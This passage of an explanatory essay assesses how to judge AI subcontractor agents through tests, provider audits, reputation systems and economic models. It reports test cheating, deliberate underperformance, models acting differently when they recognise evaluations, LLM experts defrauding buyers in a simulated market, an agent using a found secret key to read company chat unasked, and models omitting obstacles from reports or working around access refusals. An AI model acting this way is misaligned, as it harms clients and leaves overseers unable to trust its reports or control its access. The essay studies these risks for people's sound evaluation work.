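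It usually makes sense for a delegator to count cheating as failure, because an agent that found an answer key during a test hasn't shown that it can do the work without one. This can underestimate the agent, since it might have solved the task honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Discarding the attempts can overestimate the agent if it cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve, because the hardest tasks then drop out of the score. Counting cheating as success would suit only a delegator that cared only about passing a check.

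How often the agent cheated in the test is also useful evidence, so a delegator should ask for that rate as well as the score. If the delegator's only check on the invoice job is that every charge has a result next to it, an agent could mark them all as matching without opening a contract. METR believes that prompts and the wording of instructions affect how often models cheat, so the rate on the job may differ from the rate in the test. Testers can also miss some of the cheating and count it as ordinary success.

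Who controls the publication of a score also matters. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post. METR reports that this didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Setting a test for the job

An accurate score can still mislead a delegator, for example when the test tasks are unlike the job. Suppose C's test had 90 easy invoices and 10 hard ones. C could have scored 95% by getting all the easy ones and half of the hard ones right. Its success rate on hard invoices would then be 50%, worse than A's record of three out of five.

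The agent's model may also have seen the test tasks in its training data, and could remember the answers without being able to work them out. If 80 of the 100 invoices were in the training data and C got all of those right, its 95% score means it got only 15 of the 20 new ones right, or 75%.

A delegator can reduce both problems by writing its own test. For the invoice job, it could invent contracts and invoices as difficult as the real ones and keep them private. But the test needs to be fairly long. If C got 19 out of 20 right, its true success rate could plausibly be between 76% and 99%. With 190 out of 200, the range narrows to 91–97%.

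An agent may not behave normally even in a private test. In the controlled studies that Tomašev and colleagues cite, some models deliberately underperformed. A candidate that wants to be hired has little reason to do this on a bookkeeping test. It might do so on a test of whether it can get into files it shouldn't see, because a low score could lead the delegator to supervise it less, so failing that sort of test is weak evidence that the agent is harmless.

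An agent that recognises a test could also take more care than usual. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was often aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. The invented invoices should therefore look like ordinary work. After hiring, the delegator could keep mixing a few into real batches.

### When a different model does the work

Even if an agent performs normally, it may do the job with a different model from the one tested. Most agents reach their model through a provider's interface, which shows them only the answer. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, a 2025 paper on auditing these services, describes how a provider could, deliberately or by mistake, use a smaller model from the same family, a modified version or another company's model. If the provider switches models, the hired agent may not know about it either.

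A dishonest provider could make this hard to notice by switching models only some of the time. *API-TAIL* (2026) studies a provider that answers each request with a substitute model with a fixed probability. When that probability is low, most answers come from the advertised model, but the provider still saves money.

Suppose C's tested model gets 95% of invoices right, a cheaper one gets 70%, and the provider uses the cheaper one for a fifth of requests. C's real success rate would be:

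0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%

If the delegator retested C on 100 new invoices, the result would have a margin of error of about six points either way, so the retest could easily miss the drop.

Specialised audits look for differences in the text instead of counting mistakes. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that these differences can be subtle between models of the same family, and that a provider can hide them by changing the prompt or editing the output. Many other auditing methods need access that providers don't give their customers.

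Honest providers can also look suspicious, because they may run the advertised model differently from the auditor. *API-TAIL* therefore requires an audit to flag each honest service no more than 10% of the time. But if five out of 100 providers substitute models, an audit that catches all five and flags 10% of the honest ones would flag about 14 or 15 in total, only about a third of them correctly.

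A provider that recognises an audit could also use the advertised model during the audit and switch to another afterwards. The delegator would need evidence of what was running during each job, which it can't get from the answers alone.

### Attested tests in TessIndex

One possible source of such evidence is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can produce signed proof of which program it ran. Goenka, Pathak and Asthana (2026), in *TessIndex*, propose an agent registry that uses these environments to verify what agents can do:

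1. The agent's creator chooses rules, called predicates, from a shared library. Each predicate defines what evidence a type of task should produce and how to check it.
2. The agent does a sample task inside a trusted execution environment.
3. A group of verifiers compares the evidence from the run with the predicates and agrees on whether it passes.
4. If it does, the registry stores a signed proof on a blockchain and marks the agent as verified.

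The verifiers are third parties who run checking software. The system selects them partly at random, which makes it harder for an agent's creator to know whom to bribe. Each verifier must put up a stake, and its past reliability affects whether it can take part.

Goenka and colleagues don't specify how large the stake is or what a verifier would lose for approving a bad agent. These details determine whether the stake works, because a purely self-interested verifier who would lose a stake s if caught, with probability p of being caught, would accept any bribe larger than p × s. As with the deposits in the simulated online shop, the stake deters verifiers only if someone can prove that an approval was wrong.

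The test itself may be the bigger weakness, because the creator chooses the predicates and can pick easy ones. A predicate for invoice checking might require a decision on every charge and a reference to a contract clause, and an agent could supply both while getting the decisions wrong. Verified status means only that the agent can produce checkable output for its type of task. The process as described uses a single sample task, and one success is weak evidence of ability. A delegator would learn much more from a private test with 100 hard invoices, even without attestation.

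Attestation also covers only what runs inside the protected environment. If the agent calls a model hosted elsewhere, attestation can confirm the agent's own code but not which model answered. TessIndex also includes receipts proving that an agent contacted a particular outside service, such as the model provider it claimed to use, but the provider could still have substituted a cheaper model. To rule this out, the model would have to run in a protected environment too, both during the test and on the job.

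Goenka and colleagues haven't evaluated TessIndex. They leave measurements of its speed and cost to future work, along with tests of its resistance to false capability claims and corrupt verifiers. Goenka and both co-authors are affiliated with Tesseris, the organisation behind the system, so independent tests would be especially useful.

### C's test score

Taken at face value, C's independent test implies a 95% chance that C will reconcile the invoices correctly, compared with 83% for B and 57% for A, estimated from hard jobs. Correct work is worth 100, so C's work would be worth about 12 more than B's on average, before counting any loss from misuse of the data.

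This lead depends on the score applying to the real job. The test may have been short or mostly easy, C's model may have seen the answers in training, and a different model may do the work. Suppose that the delegator believes with probability q that the score applies, and would otherwise treat C as an unknown agent with a 50% chance of success. C's overall chance is then:

0.95q + 0.50(1 − q)

This equals B's 0.83 when q is about 0.74, so if the delegator is less than about 74% confident in the score, B is the better choice on ability alone. A private test with hard invoices could cheaply remove much of this doubt, but it wouldn't show what C would do with real confidential data.

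## Goal compatibility in markets where the buyer cannot check the service

How C would use the data depends on its goals, and the delegator might never find out how C used it. Economists call a service a credence good if the buyer can't tell, even afterwards, whether it was the right one. A driver whose car runs again after a garage replaces the gearbox doesn't know whether a cheaper repair would have been enough. Doctors, lawyers and financial advisers sell credence goods too. A dishonest expert can do too little (undertreatment), do more than the problem needs (overtreatment), or bill for work they didn't do (overcharging).

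Outcome records and ratings only work if somebody notices bad work, so the goals of the expert selling the service matter most when the buyer cannot check it. Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated such a market in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, using agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They gave the experts different objectives to compare the effects of these goals with those of the market's rules.

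### Four experts, four buyers and four objectives

Each buyer has a problem that is equally likely to be big or small, and only the experts can tell which. Experts can provide an expensive treatment, which costs them 6 and solves either kind of problem, or a cheap one, which costs them 2 and solves only small problems. A solved problem is worth 10 to the buyer and an unsolved one nothing, but the buyer pays either way. The experts post a price for each treatment, and each buyer then either picks an expert or stays out of the market and receives 1.6.

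Honest treatment costs 4 on average, so it creates a surplus of 6 per buyer, or 24 per round for the four buyers. If every buyer gets the cheap treatment, half the problems remain unsolved and the surplus falls to 12.

Erlei and Meub compared three sets of rules:

- **Free market.** The expert can give either treatment and charge either price.
- **Verifiability.** The buyer can see which treatment it got, so the expert has to charge the price of that treatment. This prevents overcharging but not undertreatment.
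- **Liability.** The expert has to solve the problem. This prevents undertreatment, but the expert can still overtreat or overcharge.

One sentence in the prompt set the experts' objective, which was to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, or to maximise the combined payoff. A fourth group had no stated objective.

Some markets lasted one round and others lasted 16. In half of the longer markets, buyers could recognise the experts they had dealt with before. Erlei and Meub call this reputation, although each buyer knew only about its own dealings.

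In the one-round markets with liability, every buyer hired an expert and the experts solved every problem, whatever their objective. The objective mainly affected how the two sides split the gains. Experts who were self-interested or had no objective charged about 8 for either treatment, which left the buyer with 2 and the expert with about 4.

Without liability, whether a market formed at all depended on the experts' objective. In the free market, nearly all buyers bought when the experts were maximising the combined payoff, and buyers stayed away otherwise. Experts who were self-interested or had no objective always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one.

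Under verifiability, buyers could in theory have inferred an expert's incentives from its prices. An expert earns more from the treatment with the larger margin over cost, so equal margins leave it no financial reason to choose the wrong one. Self-interested experts charged an average of 5 and 9, a margin of 3 on each treatment, but no buyer hired them. Experts without an objective charged 4 and 7. Their margins of 2 and 1 favoured undertreatment, yet every buyer hired one. The buyers seem to have compared price levels and ignored the incentives.

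The buyers were probably right to avoid the self-interested experts, who planned widespread fraud even though their prices gave them little reason to cheat. But language-model buyers can also be too suspicious. In an earlier experiment, reported in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025), they refused to hire experts whose prices signalled honesty, even though hiring them offered clearly more than staying out of the market.

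### How much the objective mattered beside reputation

These averages come from the 16-round markets, with 15 markets for each combination. Erlei and Meub left liability out of these markets because it had already solved the problem in one round.

| Measure | Market | No objective | Own payoff | Fairness | Combined payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who hired an expert | Free | 77% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
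| | Free, with reputation | 88% | 78% | 99% | 100% |
| | Verifiability | 99% | 89% | 94% | 100% |
| | Verifiability, with reputation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Big problems undertreated | Free | 100% | 100% | 2% | 6% |
| | Free, with reputation | 87% | 100% | 5% | 3% |
| | Verifiability | 100% | 97% | 0% | 3% |
| | Verifiability, with reputation | 99% | 100% | 2% | 13% |
| Total income per round | Free | 14.6 | 15.2 | 22.2 | 21.7 |
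| | Free, with reputation | 20.2 | 9.8 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| | Verifiability | 8.0 | 9.9 | 19.6 | 23.5 |
| | Verifiability, with reputation | 15.2 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 21.2 |

The experts' objective affected fraud far more than reputation did. Undertreatment averaged 98% among experts who were self-interested or had no objective and 4% among the others. Reputation never changed undertreatment by more than 13 percentage points, and in some markets undertreatment rose slightly with reputation. In the free market, overcharging was also much more common among experts who were self-interested or had no objective, at 62–100% compared with 4–21% among the others.

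The large apparent effects of reputation on income came mostly from differences in the share of buyers with small problems. In the markets with verifiability and no objective, income was 8.0 without reputation and 15.2 with it, although undertreatment and prices barely differed. A buyer who gets the cheap treatment receives 10 if its problem was small and nothing if it was big. The average payoffs therefore imply that about 40% of the problems were small without reputation and 58% with it, when the design called for 50%. Such differences also explain most of the apparent drop in income with reputation in the markets with self-interested experts and no verifiability.

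Reputation could also do little to help buyers in the experiment, because all four experts in a market had the same objective. A buyer who recognised a dishonest expert could only switch to one who was just as dishonest. The results show the value of hiring an expert with compatible goals, but not whether a buyer can find one when experts' goals differ.

Buyers could have protected themselves by staying out of the market. With an even mix of problems, an undertreated buyer receives 5 on average, so hiring an expert is better than staying out only if the price is below 3.40. In the free markets with high fraud, buyers paid between 3.95 and 4.66 on average. They should have noticed the undertreatment, since nothing else could leave a problem unsolved. Competition under verifiability lowered the average price to between 2.67 and 2.89, which made even a dishonest expert worth hiring. A low price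 can't protect the delegator in this way, because no discount on checking invoices would make up for a loss of 500.

Honest experts didn't do well either. Those maximising the combined payoff charged so little in the free market that they lost about 1 per round, and a real company couldn't keep running such an agent without a subsidy.

Erlei and Meub compared their results with an earlier experiment on people. In that experiment, undertreatment by human experts fell from 73% in the free market to 36% with both verifiability and reputation, so these institutions can help. GPT-5.1's fraud rate was more extreme, close to either 0% or 100% depending on its instructions.

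The study does not show that GPT-5.1 cheats its clients by default. The prompt for every expert described the situation as a game and told it to find a strategy, which may have encouraged it to treat the buyers as opponents. The study used only that model. A delegator hiring an unfamiliar agent also can't see the sentence that sets the agent's objective.

### Compatible goals, identical goals and other loyalties

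None of the four objectives put the buyer's payoff first. Experts whose objective was fairness or combined payoffs still treated big problems properly almost every time, so their goals were compatible with the buyer's on that decision, though not identical.

Goal compatibility on one decision doesn't guarantee it on another. Experts who cared about fairness overtreated between 25% and 39% of small problems. Under verifiability without reputation, they charged on average about 4.2 for the cheap treatment and 6.4 for the expensive one. At these prices, the cheap treatment for a small problem leaves the buyer with 5.8 and the expert with 2.2. The expensive one leaves them with 3.6 and 0.4, which is slightly more equal but worse for both. This fits Herrmann and colleagues' distinction between trusting an agent with one kind of decision and trusting it with all of them.

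A subcontractor for the invoice job therefore doesn't need to care about the delegator's profits. Its only goal could be to get paid or to finish quickly, as long as this doesn't lead it to approve false charges or misuse the data.

Loyalty to another principal is a different problem, as with the two assistants bidding for the same holiday accommodation. The subcontractor checking invoices might also work for one of the suppliers, which would benefit from seeing its rivals' contract terms. The delegator should ask agents directly about their other clients, and it shouldn't give the job to an agent whose other clients would gain from the data.

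### Inferring goals from conduct

When a delegator can't see a candidate's goals, it can still ask how likely the candidate's behaviour would be if its goals were compatible and how likely if they weren't. Bayes' rule turns these two probabilities into a new estimate. It is easiest to apply to odds, which are the probability that the goals are compatible divided by the probability that they aren't:

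new odds = old odds × P(behaviour if compatible) ÷ P(behaviour if incompatible)

Suppose the delegator starts with a 0.90 probability that a candidate is compatible, or odds of 9 to 1. On a routine job, a compatible candidate acts honestly with probability 0.99 and an incompatible one with probability 0.97, because cheating would gain it almost nothing. One honest routine job multiplies the odds by 0.99 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 1.02, raising them only to about 9.2 to 1.

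The delegator could instead set up a trial in which the candidate would gain by cheating, for example by leaving valuable data within reach and giving the candidate reason to think nobody would notice if it copied the data. A compatible candidate still acts honestly with probability 0.99, but an incompatible one does so with probability 0.30. An honest result therefore multiplies the odds that the candidate is compatible by 0.99 ÷ 0.30 = 3.3.

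| Evidence | Probability of compatible goals | Expected loss from misuse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 50 |
| One honest routine job | 0.90 | 49 |
| Fifty honest routine jobs | 0.96 | 19 |
| One honest trial | 0.97 | 16 |
| Two honest trials | 0.99 | 5 |
| Cheating in one trial | 0.11 | 443 |

The last column assumes that a candidate with incompatible goals would certainly misuse the data and cost the delegator 500. It would take 59 honest routine jobs to match one honest trial.

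The estimate from routine jobs is also fragile because it depends on the difference between 0.99 and 0.97, which a delegator could hardly measure. If an incompatible candidate acts honestly on 98% of routine jobs, fifty such jobs raise the estimate only to 0.94. If it acts honestly on 99% to build trust, they don't raise the estimate at all. The estimate from the trial is less sensitive to such errors. Even if an incompatible candidate would pass 50% of the time instead of 30%, one honest result still raises the estimate to 0.95.

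The starting probability of 0.90 is an assumption, and other delegators may start from a different value. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) measured how trustworthy 20 models expect a stranger to be. It used the Trust Game, in which one player sends money to another, the amount triples, and the receiver decides how much to return. A model saw five past exchanges and predicted what share the next receiver would return. The study used that prediction to generate five new exchanges, and repeated the process until the model's answers reflected its own expectations more than the examples.

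In a game where receivers decide how much money to return, humans return 37% on average. GPT-4.1's predictions were the closest to human behaviour, while GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast predicted lower returns. Some models' answers clustered around two different values. Returning money in a game isn't the same as having compatible goals, but the variation suggests that two delegators could disagree about a candidate before either has seen it act. A delegator that started at 0.50 would reach only 0.77 after one honest trial, leaving an expected loss of 116.

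### When the candidate recognises the trial

An incompatible candidate that recognises a trial has every reason to behave as it would on a routine job. If it always recognises the trial, an honest result multiplies the odds by only 1.02 and the estimate stays at 0.90. If it recognises half of all trials, its chance of acting honestly is:

0.5 × 0.97 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.635

One honest trial then raises the estimate to 0.93.

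Repeating the same trial doesn't necessarily help. Suppose half of incompatible candidates always recognise this kind of trial and the other half never do. Ten honest results would raise the estimate only to 0.96, because they mostly rule out the candidates that never recognise the trial. A delegator that treated each trial as a fresh 50% chance would wrongly arrive at 0.999. Using several different kinds of trial would be much more informative than repeating one kind ten times.

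Current models often recognise tests. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported causal evidence that models act covertly less often when they know they are being evaluated. This behaviour makes a trial uninformative when the model recognises it as a test.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes newer results from Apollo. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41% of samples at the second-highest effort setting Apollo reports and 51% at the highest. GPT-5.5 showed it in 28% of samples at the second-highest setting. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour gave little evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because Astra recognised the tests so often and Apollo had only three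 days for testing.

Models seem to be increasingly aware of when they are being tested. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, according to OpenAI's system card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra. These measurements count only what a model writes in its reasoning, so a model could recognise more tests than they suggest.

A trial that closely resembles real work is harder for an agent to recognize as a test. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past use of agents, kept each conversation up to the final step, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue in a simulated workspace. Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of these tasks, far less often than in Apollo's tests. Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct, and Sol received 73. The gap was about as large when OpenAI left out every task in which either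 model had shown awareness, so open recognition of the test doesn't explain Astra's better result.

The simulation still wasn't perfect. When another model had to pick the real version of a task from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

A delegator could copy this method by giving candidates an old batch of real invoices, with the names and prices replaced by invented ones. The trial should also include the kind of temptation the delegator is worried about. An agent that is loyal to a supplier might ignore an easy chance to overcharge the delegator but pass a rival's prices to that supplier, so a trial where the only temptation is money for the agent's owner would miss the problem.

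### Capability and scope-keeping

An agent can also misuse its access without a hidden agenda. In one of OpenAI's simulated tasks, an employee asked Astra to find out why a system was sending duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret access key in the settings of a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, the company's chat system, without asking. It was apparently trying to do what the employee wanted. OpenAI attributes most such misconduct to eagerness to finish the task and a habit of assuming that anything not clearly prohibited is allowed.

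More capable models don't necessarily stay within their limits better. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. It sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when this could be unsafe, and it was less reliable at explaining what it had done. OpenAI had also made it less likely to give up on a task, and the company's head of safety systems said this persistence was hard to balance against staying within scope.

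This trade-off is awkward for a delegator that relies on outcome records. An agent that works around every obstacle will finish more jobs and look better on record, even if one of the obstacles was a restriction on confidential files. Even a high score on a valid benchmark has the same weakness unless the testers count overstepping as failure.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional work. The two models did about equally well on most alignment tests, but GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. If these results are right, a delegator that switched to the newer model would get better work but no better protection against misuse, and it might hear less about what went wrong.

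Tests of whether agents stay within their authorised task can also differ on which model is safer. In one OpenAI test, when agents met barriers such as refused access to a file, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around them in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) found the opposite order in simulated security work, where Astra was more likely than Sol to go beyond what its task authorised. Both results could be correct, since a model can respect an explicit refusal and still overstep when its instructions don't state the limit. The delegator should state clearly which files the subcontractor may use and for what purpose, then test candidates under those same instructions.

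### What the three candidates' conduct shows

Suppose the delegator initially puts goal compatibility at 0.90 for all three candidates. If A was honest in all fifty of its jobs, the estimate for A rises to 0.96. A's two failures needn't count against it here, because an honest agent can get a hard job wrong. But most of A's jobs were easy, and if none of them gave it anything worth taking, the estimate stays close to 0.90, because even a candidate with incompatible goals might have done them all honestly.

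B's one honest trial raises the estimate for B to 0.97 if B didn't recognise it as a trial. If an incompatible agent had a 50% chance of recognising it, the estimate is 0.93 and the expected loss is 33 instead of 16. The delegator should therefore find out how the trial worked before giving B much credit for it.

C's endorsements and test score don't show how it behaves when it could gain from cheating, so C stays at 0.90, with an expected loss of 50. If C behaved honestly in one well-disguised trial, it would match B on this signal.

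## Whether an AI agent has a lasting identity for a reputation to attach to

B's honest trial is useful evidence only if the same agent will handle the invoices. B's operator, the person or company that runs it, could replace the underlying model overnight and keep the same name and ratings. The delegator would then be hiring a different agent from the one that earned those ratings. Test scores and job records have the same weakness.

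Hu and colleagues argue that this makes reputation unworkable for language-model agents. They list eight conditions that reputation needs if it is to inform others and also give the rated party a reason to behave well:

| Condition | What it requires | Why an AI agent may fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The rated party still exists | The name stays while the parts behind it change |
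| Behavioural continuity | Past conduct predicts future conduct | A new prompt or model changes behaviour |
| Iteration | The same parties deal with each other repeatedly | The operator can replace the agent between jobs |
| Memory | The party and the community both remember | The operator can erase or edit the agent's memory |
| Observability | Others can learn what the party did | The agent may behave differently during a test |
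| Sanction sensitivity | A bad reputation hurts | Lost business leaves no lasting mark on the model |
| Costly identity | A new name is expensive | A fresh copy costs almost nothing |
| Social learning | Others learn from a party's punishment | Each agent sees only its own context |

People roughly meet these conditions because each person has a single body, which persists, can suffer and has no cheap copies. Hu and colleagues name four features that set language-model agents apart:

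- **Modular assemblage.** An agent consists of replaceable parts, such as its model, instructions, tools and memory. One name can even cover several agents running on different models.
- **Persona fluidity.** An agent's character depends on text that the operator can rewrite. In one study they cite, giving a model a persona made its output up to six times as toxic.
- **Detachable memory.** A model's parameters don't change while it works, so any lesson from a punishment has to sit in its context or in a separate store. Another study they cite planted false memories in agents with a 98.2% success rate, just by sending them queries.
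- **Trivial fungibility.** Anyone with access to an agent's parts can copy, delete or replace it at almost no cost.

The paper's title refers to dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has two or more distinct personality states. Courts have never agreed on how to assign responsibility in such cases. Hu and colleagues expect assigning responsibility to AI agents to be harder, because agents lack even a shared body.

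They also describe several ways to cheat a reputation system. An operator can put a different model behind a well-rated name, or escape a bad record by taking a new name. A rival can copy a trusted agent, modify the copy and benefit from its resemblance to the original. ERC-8004 doesn't prevent any of this, because it attaches ratings to a token, not to the software currently running under it.

### Limits set in advance

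Hu and colleagues conclude that delegators should constrain agents in advance instead of rating them afterwards. They propose tying an agent's identity to its exact configuration, monitoring its actions as it works, and using software to restrict or stop it when it departs from what its operator declared. For the invoice job, the delegator could give the subcontractor only the contracts it needs and block any attempt to send them elsewhere.

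Zhang and colleagues point out that a reputation score doesn't limit how much money a buyer puts at risk. Spending limits are therefore useful even when an agent's ratings are excellent. But these limits don't show which candidate can reconcile the invoices, so the delegator still needs evidence of ability.

Past results can provide some of that evidence even if the threat of punishment doesn't affect the agent, as long as the agent stays roughly the same. Fixed parameters may even help, because a model that can't learn from punishment also won't learn bad behavior from one job to the next. Hu and colleagues reply that providers update models without notice and that personas drift during long conversations. These are good reasons to check what has changed, but they don't justify ignoring every record.

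Hu and colleagues accept that reputation worked in RepuNet, the gossip-based system, because its agents kept the same identities and configurations and nobody attacked it. If so, reputation could also work on other platforms that ensure those conditions.

Hu and colleagues doubt that better models will solve the problem. Safer training could make personas steadier, but it wouldn't stop an operator from replacing the model. Models that kept learning after release would have a more durable memory, but their behaviour would also keep changing.

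### The operator as the party with something to lose

Perhaps the operator has a reputation even if the agent doesn't. A company that runs an invoice-checking agent still exists after it changes models. It remembers complaints, loses income when customers leave, and can rewrite the agent's instructions. In Yang and colleagues' market, sellers fabricated less when they received automated explanations of why their reputation had dropped. An operator could keep such an explanation in the agent's instructions, so the agent's conduct would respond to lost business even though its model learned nothing.

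Hu and colleagues accept that this works for today's services with identifiable operators, which they call Level 1. At Level 2, agents hire other agents, and the person at the top of the chain is blamed for conduct they barely understand or control. At Level 3, nobody is responsible for the agents, such as abandoned ones that are still running and ones that cover their own costs from cryptocurrency wallets. Hu and colleagues believe the web is moving towards Levels 2 and 3.

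Hu and colleagues may underrate the operator. They argue that companies can have reputations without having bodies because shareholders, executives and employees suffer if the company does badly. The same is true of a company that runs agents. Limited control at Level 2 weakens the operator's incentive but doesn't remove it. An operator that can't predict every action can still choose the model, restrict its access and decide which subcontractors it may hire. A delegator can avoid Level 3 by refusing to give confidential data to an agent with no identifiable owner. Hu and colleagues give examples of ownerless agents but no figures on how common these agents are.

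The bigger difficulty is that an operator may be anonymous. An anonymous operator's fear of loss protects the delegator only if it would lose more by abandoning the agent's name than it could gain by cheating.

### When betrayal pays

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) presents an economic model of this choice. Reputation in the model has a level, which is how good an agent's ratings are, and a maturity, which is how much recent evidence supports them. Both run from 0 to 1, and together they determine how much business clients entrust to the agent. In the numerical examples, this volume is the square root of level × maturity, so an agent with a level of 0.9 attracts a volume of 0.3 if its maturity is 0.1, and 0.9 if its maturity is 0.9.

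In each period, the agent (or its operator) either works honestly for a fee or betrays its clients by taking a share of what they entrusted to it. After a betrayal, it pays a reset cost and continues with a damaged reputation or under a new name. It can then build its reputation and betray clients again, a pattern that *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) calls oscillation.

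The comparison is simplest if reputation changes so slowly that the volume stays constant. For an agent that would restart under a new name and then work honestly, the two choices are worth:

honesty = fee × volume ÷ (1 − β)

betrayal = share taken × volume − reset cost + β × fee × new volume ÷ (1 − β)

Here β is the value of income one period from now relative to the same income today. An honest agent earns fee × volume in every period, so the first formula is the sum fee × volume × (1 + β + β² + …). The last term in the second formula is what the agent earns under its new name. Betrayal is more profitable than honesty when the second formula gives a larger value than the first.

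Gatta and colleagues use illustrative values and leave comparisons with real markets for later work. They set the fee at 6% of volume, the share a betrayer can take at 70%, the cost of a reset at 0.05, the volume a new name attracts at 0.01, and β at 0.9. With these values, honesty is worth 0.6 × volume and betrayal is worth 0.7 × volume − 0.0446, so betrayal pays more once the volume exceeds 0.446.

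| | Honesty | Betrayal | Honesty with a stake | Betrayal with a stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume 0.3 | 0.180 | 0.165 | 0.171 | 0.135 |
| Volume 0.8 | 0.480 | 0.515 | 0.456 | 0.435 |

The less established agent does better by staying honest, but the more established one, without a stake, does better by cheating. A better reputation increases both the future fees an agent would lose by cheating and the amount it can steal today. In this example, each extra unit of volume adds 0.7 to the value of cheating and only 0.6 to the value of honesty. A long record of good work, which would normally reassure a delegator, can therefore make cheating worthwhile.

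The volume above which betrayal would pay depends heavily on the reset cost. It would be about 0.15 at a reset cost of 0.02 and about 0.95 at a reset cost of 0.10. With no reset cost, betrayal would pay at any volume.

It depends just as much on how far ahead the agent looks. If β is 0.95 instead of 0.9, honesty is worth 1.2 × volume, and betrayal isn't worthwhile at any volume. Reputation increases the temptation to betray when β is below about 0.914 and reduces it when β is higher, so the example is close to the boundary. Gatta and colleagues link a higher β to clients arriving more often, which suggests that an agent with steady work has more reason to protect its name. An agent about to shut down has much less. Lei and colleagues cite research on human eBay sellers whose negative feedback rose by 44% before they left the site.

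The simple formulas make honesty look better than it is by assuming that good work costs nothing and that a betrayer never rebuilds its business. They also leave out the chance that a small honest agent will grow, which makes honesty look worse. When Gatta and colleagues solved the full model by computer, the simple threshold was accurate for very slow changes in reputation but less so as changes sped up. In AI-Work, the latest job makes up a third of an established agent's score, so reputation changes much too fast for the simple threshold to be accurate.

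An agent also has more reason to cheat if part of its good record survives. In the full model, betrayal generally benefited the agent in fewer situations when it had to restart under a new name than when it could keep its old name with a lower rating. Misuse of the invoice data could be worse, because the delegator might never discover it, and the subcontractor would then keep its name, its ratings and whatever it gained.

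### What stakes cost honest agents

The last two columns of the table add a stake of 10% of volume, which the agent forfeits if it betrays its clients. With this stake, honesty is the better choice even at the highest possible volume, 1. A stake of about 8% would be just enough.

But an honest agent has to lock up as much money as a dishonest one. If it could otherwise earn 3% per period on that money, a 10% stake reduces its income by 5%, from 0.060 to 0.057 per unit of volume. A small operator might not have the money.

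Stakes can also make the work worse. Gatta and colleagues show that an agent that always stays honest puts less effort into quality as the required stake rises, because extra business becomes less profitable. Its effort also falls as its rating improves, since it has less to gain from improving the rating further, but rises as its record matures. They recommend the smallest stake that prevents betrayal. Paying interest on the deposit would reduce the burden.

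A larger stake can increase the temptation to cheat if locking up money is expensive enough. In the example, this could happen if locking up the deposit cost more than 10% of its value per period. Under the model's assumptions, and when reputation changes very slowly, the increase is never enough to make cheating profitable for an agent that would otherwise stay honest. Gatta and colleagues haven't worked out what happens when the cost of the stake exceeds the agent's fees.

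### Why cheap names make newcomers suspect

An agent that betrays a client and then changes its name loses business partly because clients distrust newcomers. Friedman and Resnick (2001) proved in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that this distrust is hard to avoid when names are free.

In their model, players meet in random pairs and see the full history of each other's names. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, they earn nothing. When nobody can change names, players can keep everyone cooperating by punishing those who cheated in the previous round.

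This arrangement fails when players can change names for free. If everyone trusts newcomers, a player can cheat and change its name every round, earning 2 each time instead of 1. Established players can prevent this by cheating newcomers at first while the newcomers cooperate. A player that cheats and changes its name still gains an extra 1 immediately, but it earns −1 instead of 1 when it next meets an established player. Keeping the old name is therefore better if the player expects to stay in the game.

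Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population with occasional mistakes or a few malicious players, no stable arrangement achieves much more cooperation than making newcomers accept poor treatment at first. In theory, everyone could trust newcomers under a harsher rule, where all players stop cooperating for good if anyone ever cheats. But a single mistake would then end cooperation across the whole market.

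This hurts honest newcomers. C has no job record, and the delegator can't tell whether it is new or has abandoned a bad name. Starting C at 0.50 puts it at a disadvantage until it builds a good record, whereas AI-Work starts newcomers at the community average, which makes a fresh name more attractive. If the delegator has other evidence about C, such as the result of a private test, it can treat C better than an unknown name.

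Friedman and Resnick consider two remedies. An entry fee makes names costly, but it excludes people who can't afford it. Alternatively, an issuer could give each person a single pseudonym for each market without revealing who they are. For AI agents, the issuer would have to limit the number of pseudonyms per operator, since one operator can create any number of agents.

Owners can also transfer names to someone else, as they can with ERC-8004 tokens. Friedman and Resnick discuss work by the economist Steven Tadelis on sellers who trade names. A skilled seller's name can pass to a less skilled one, which makes the name less informative. But the chance to sell a good name gives owners a reason to behave well until they give it up. A delegator should therefore check whether a candidate's token has changed owners since it earned its ratings.

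### Tying a record to a version and an owner

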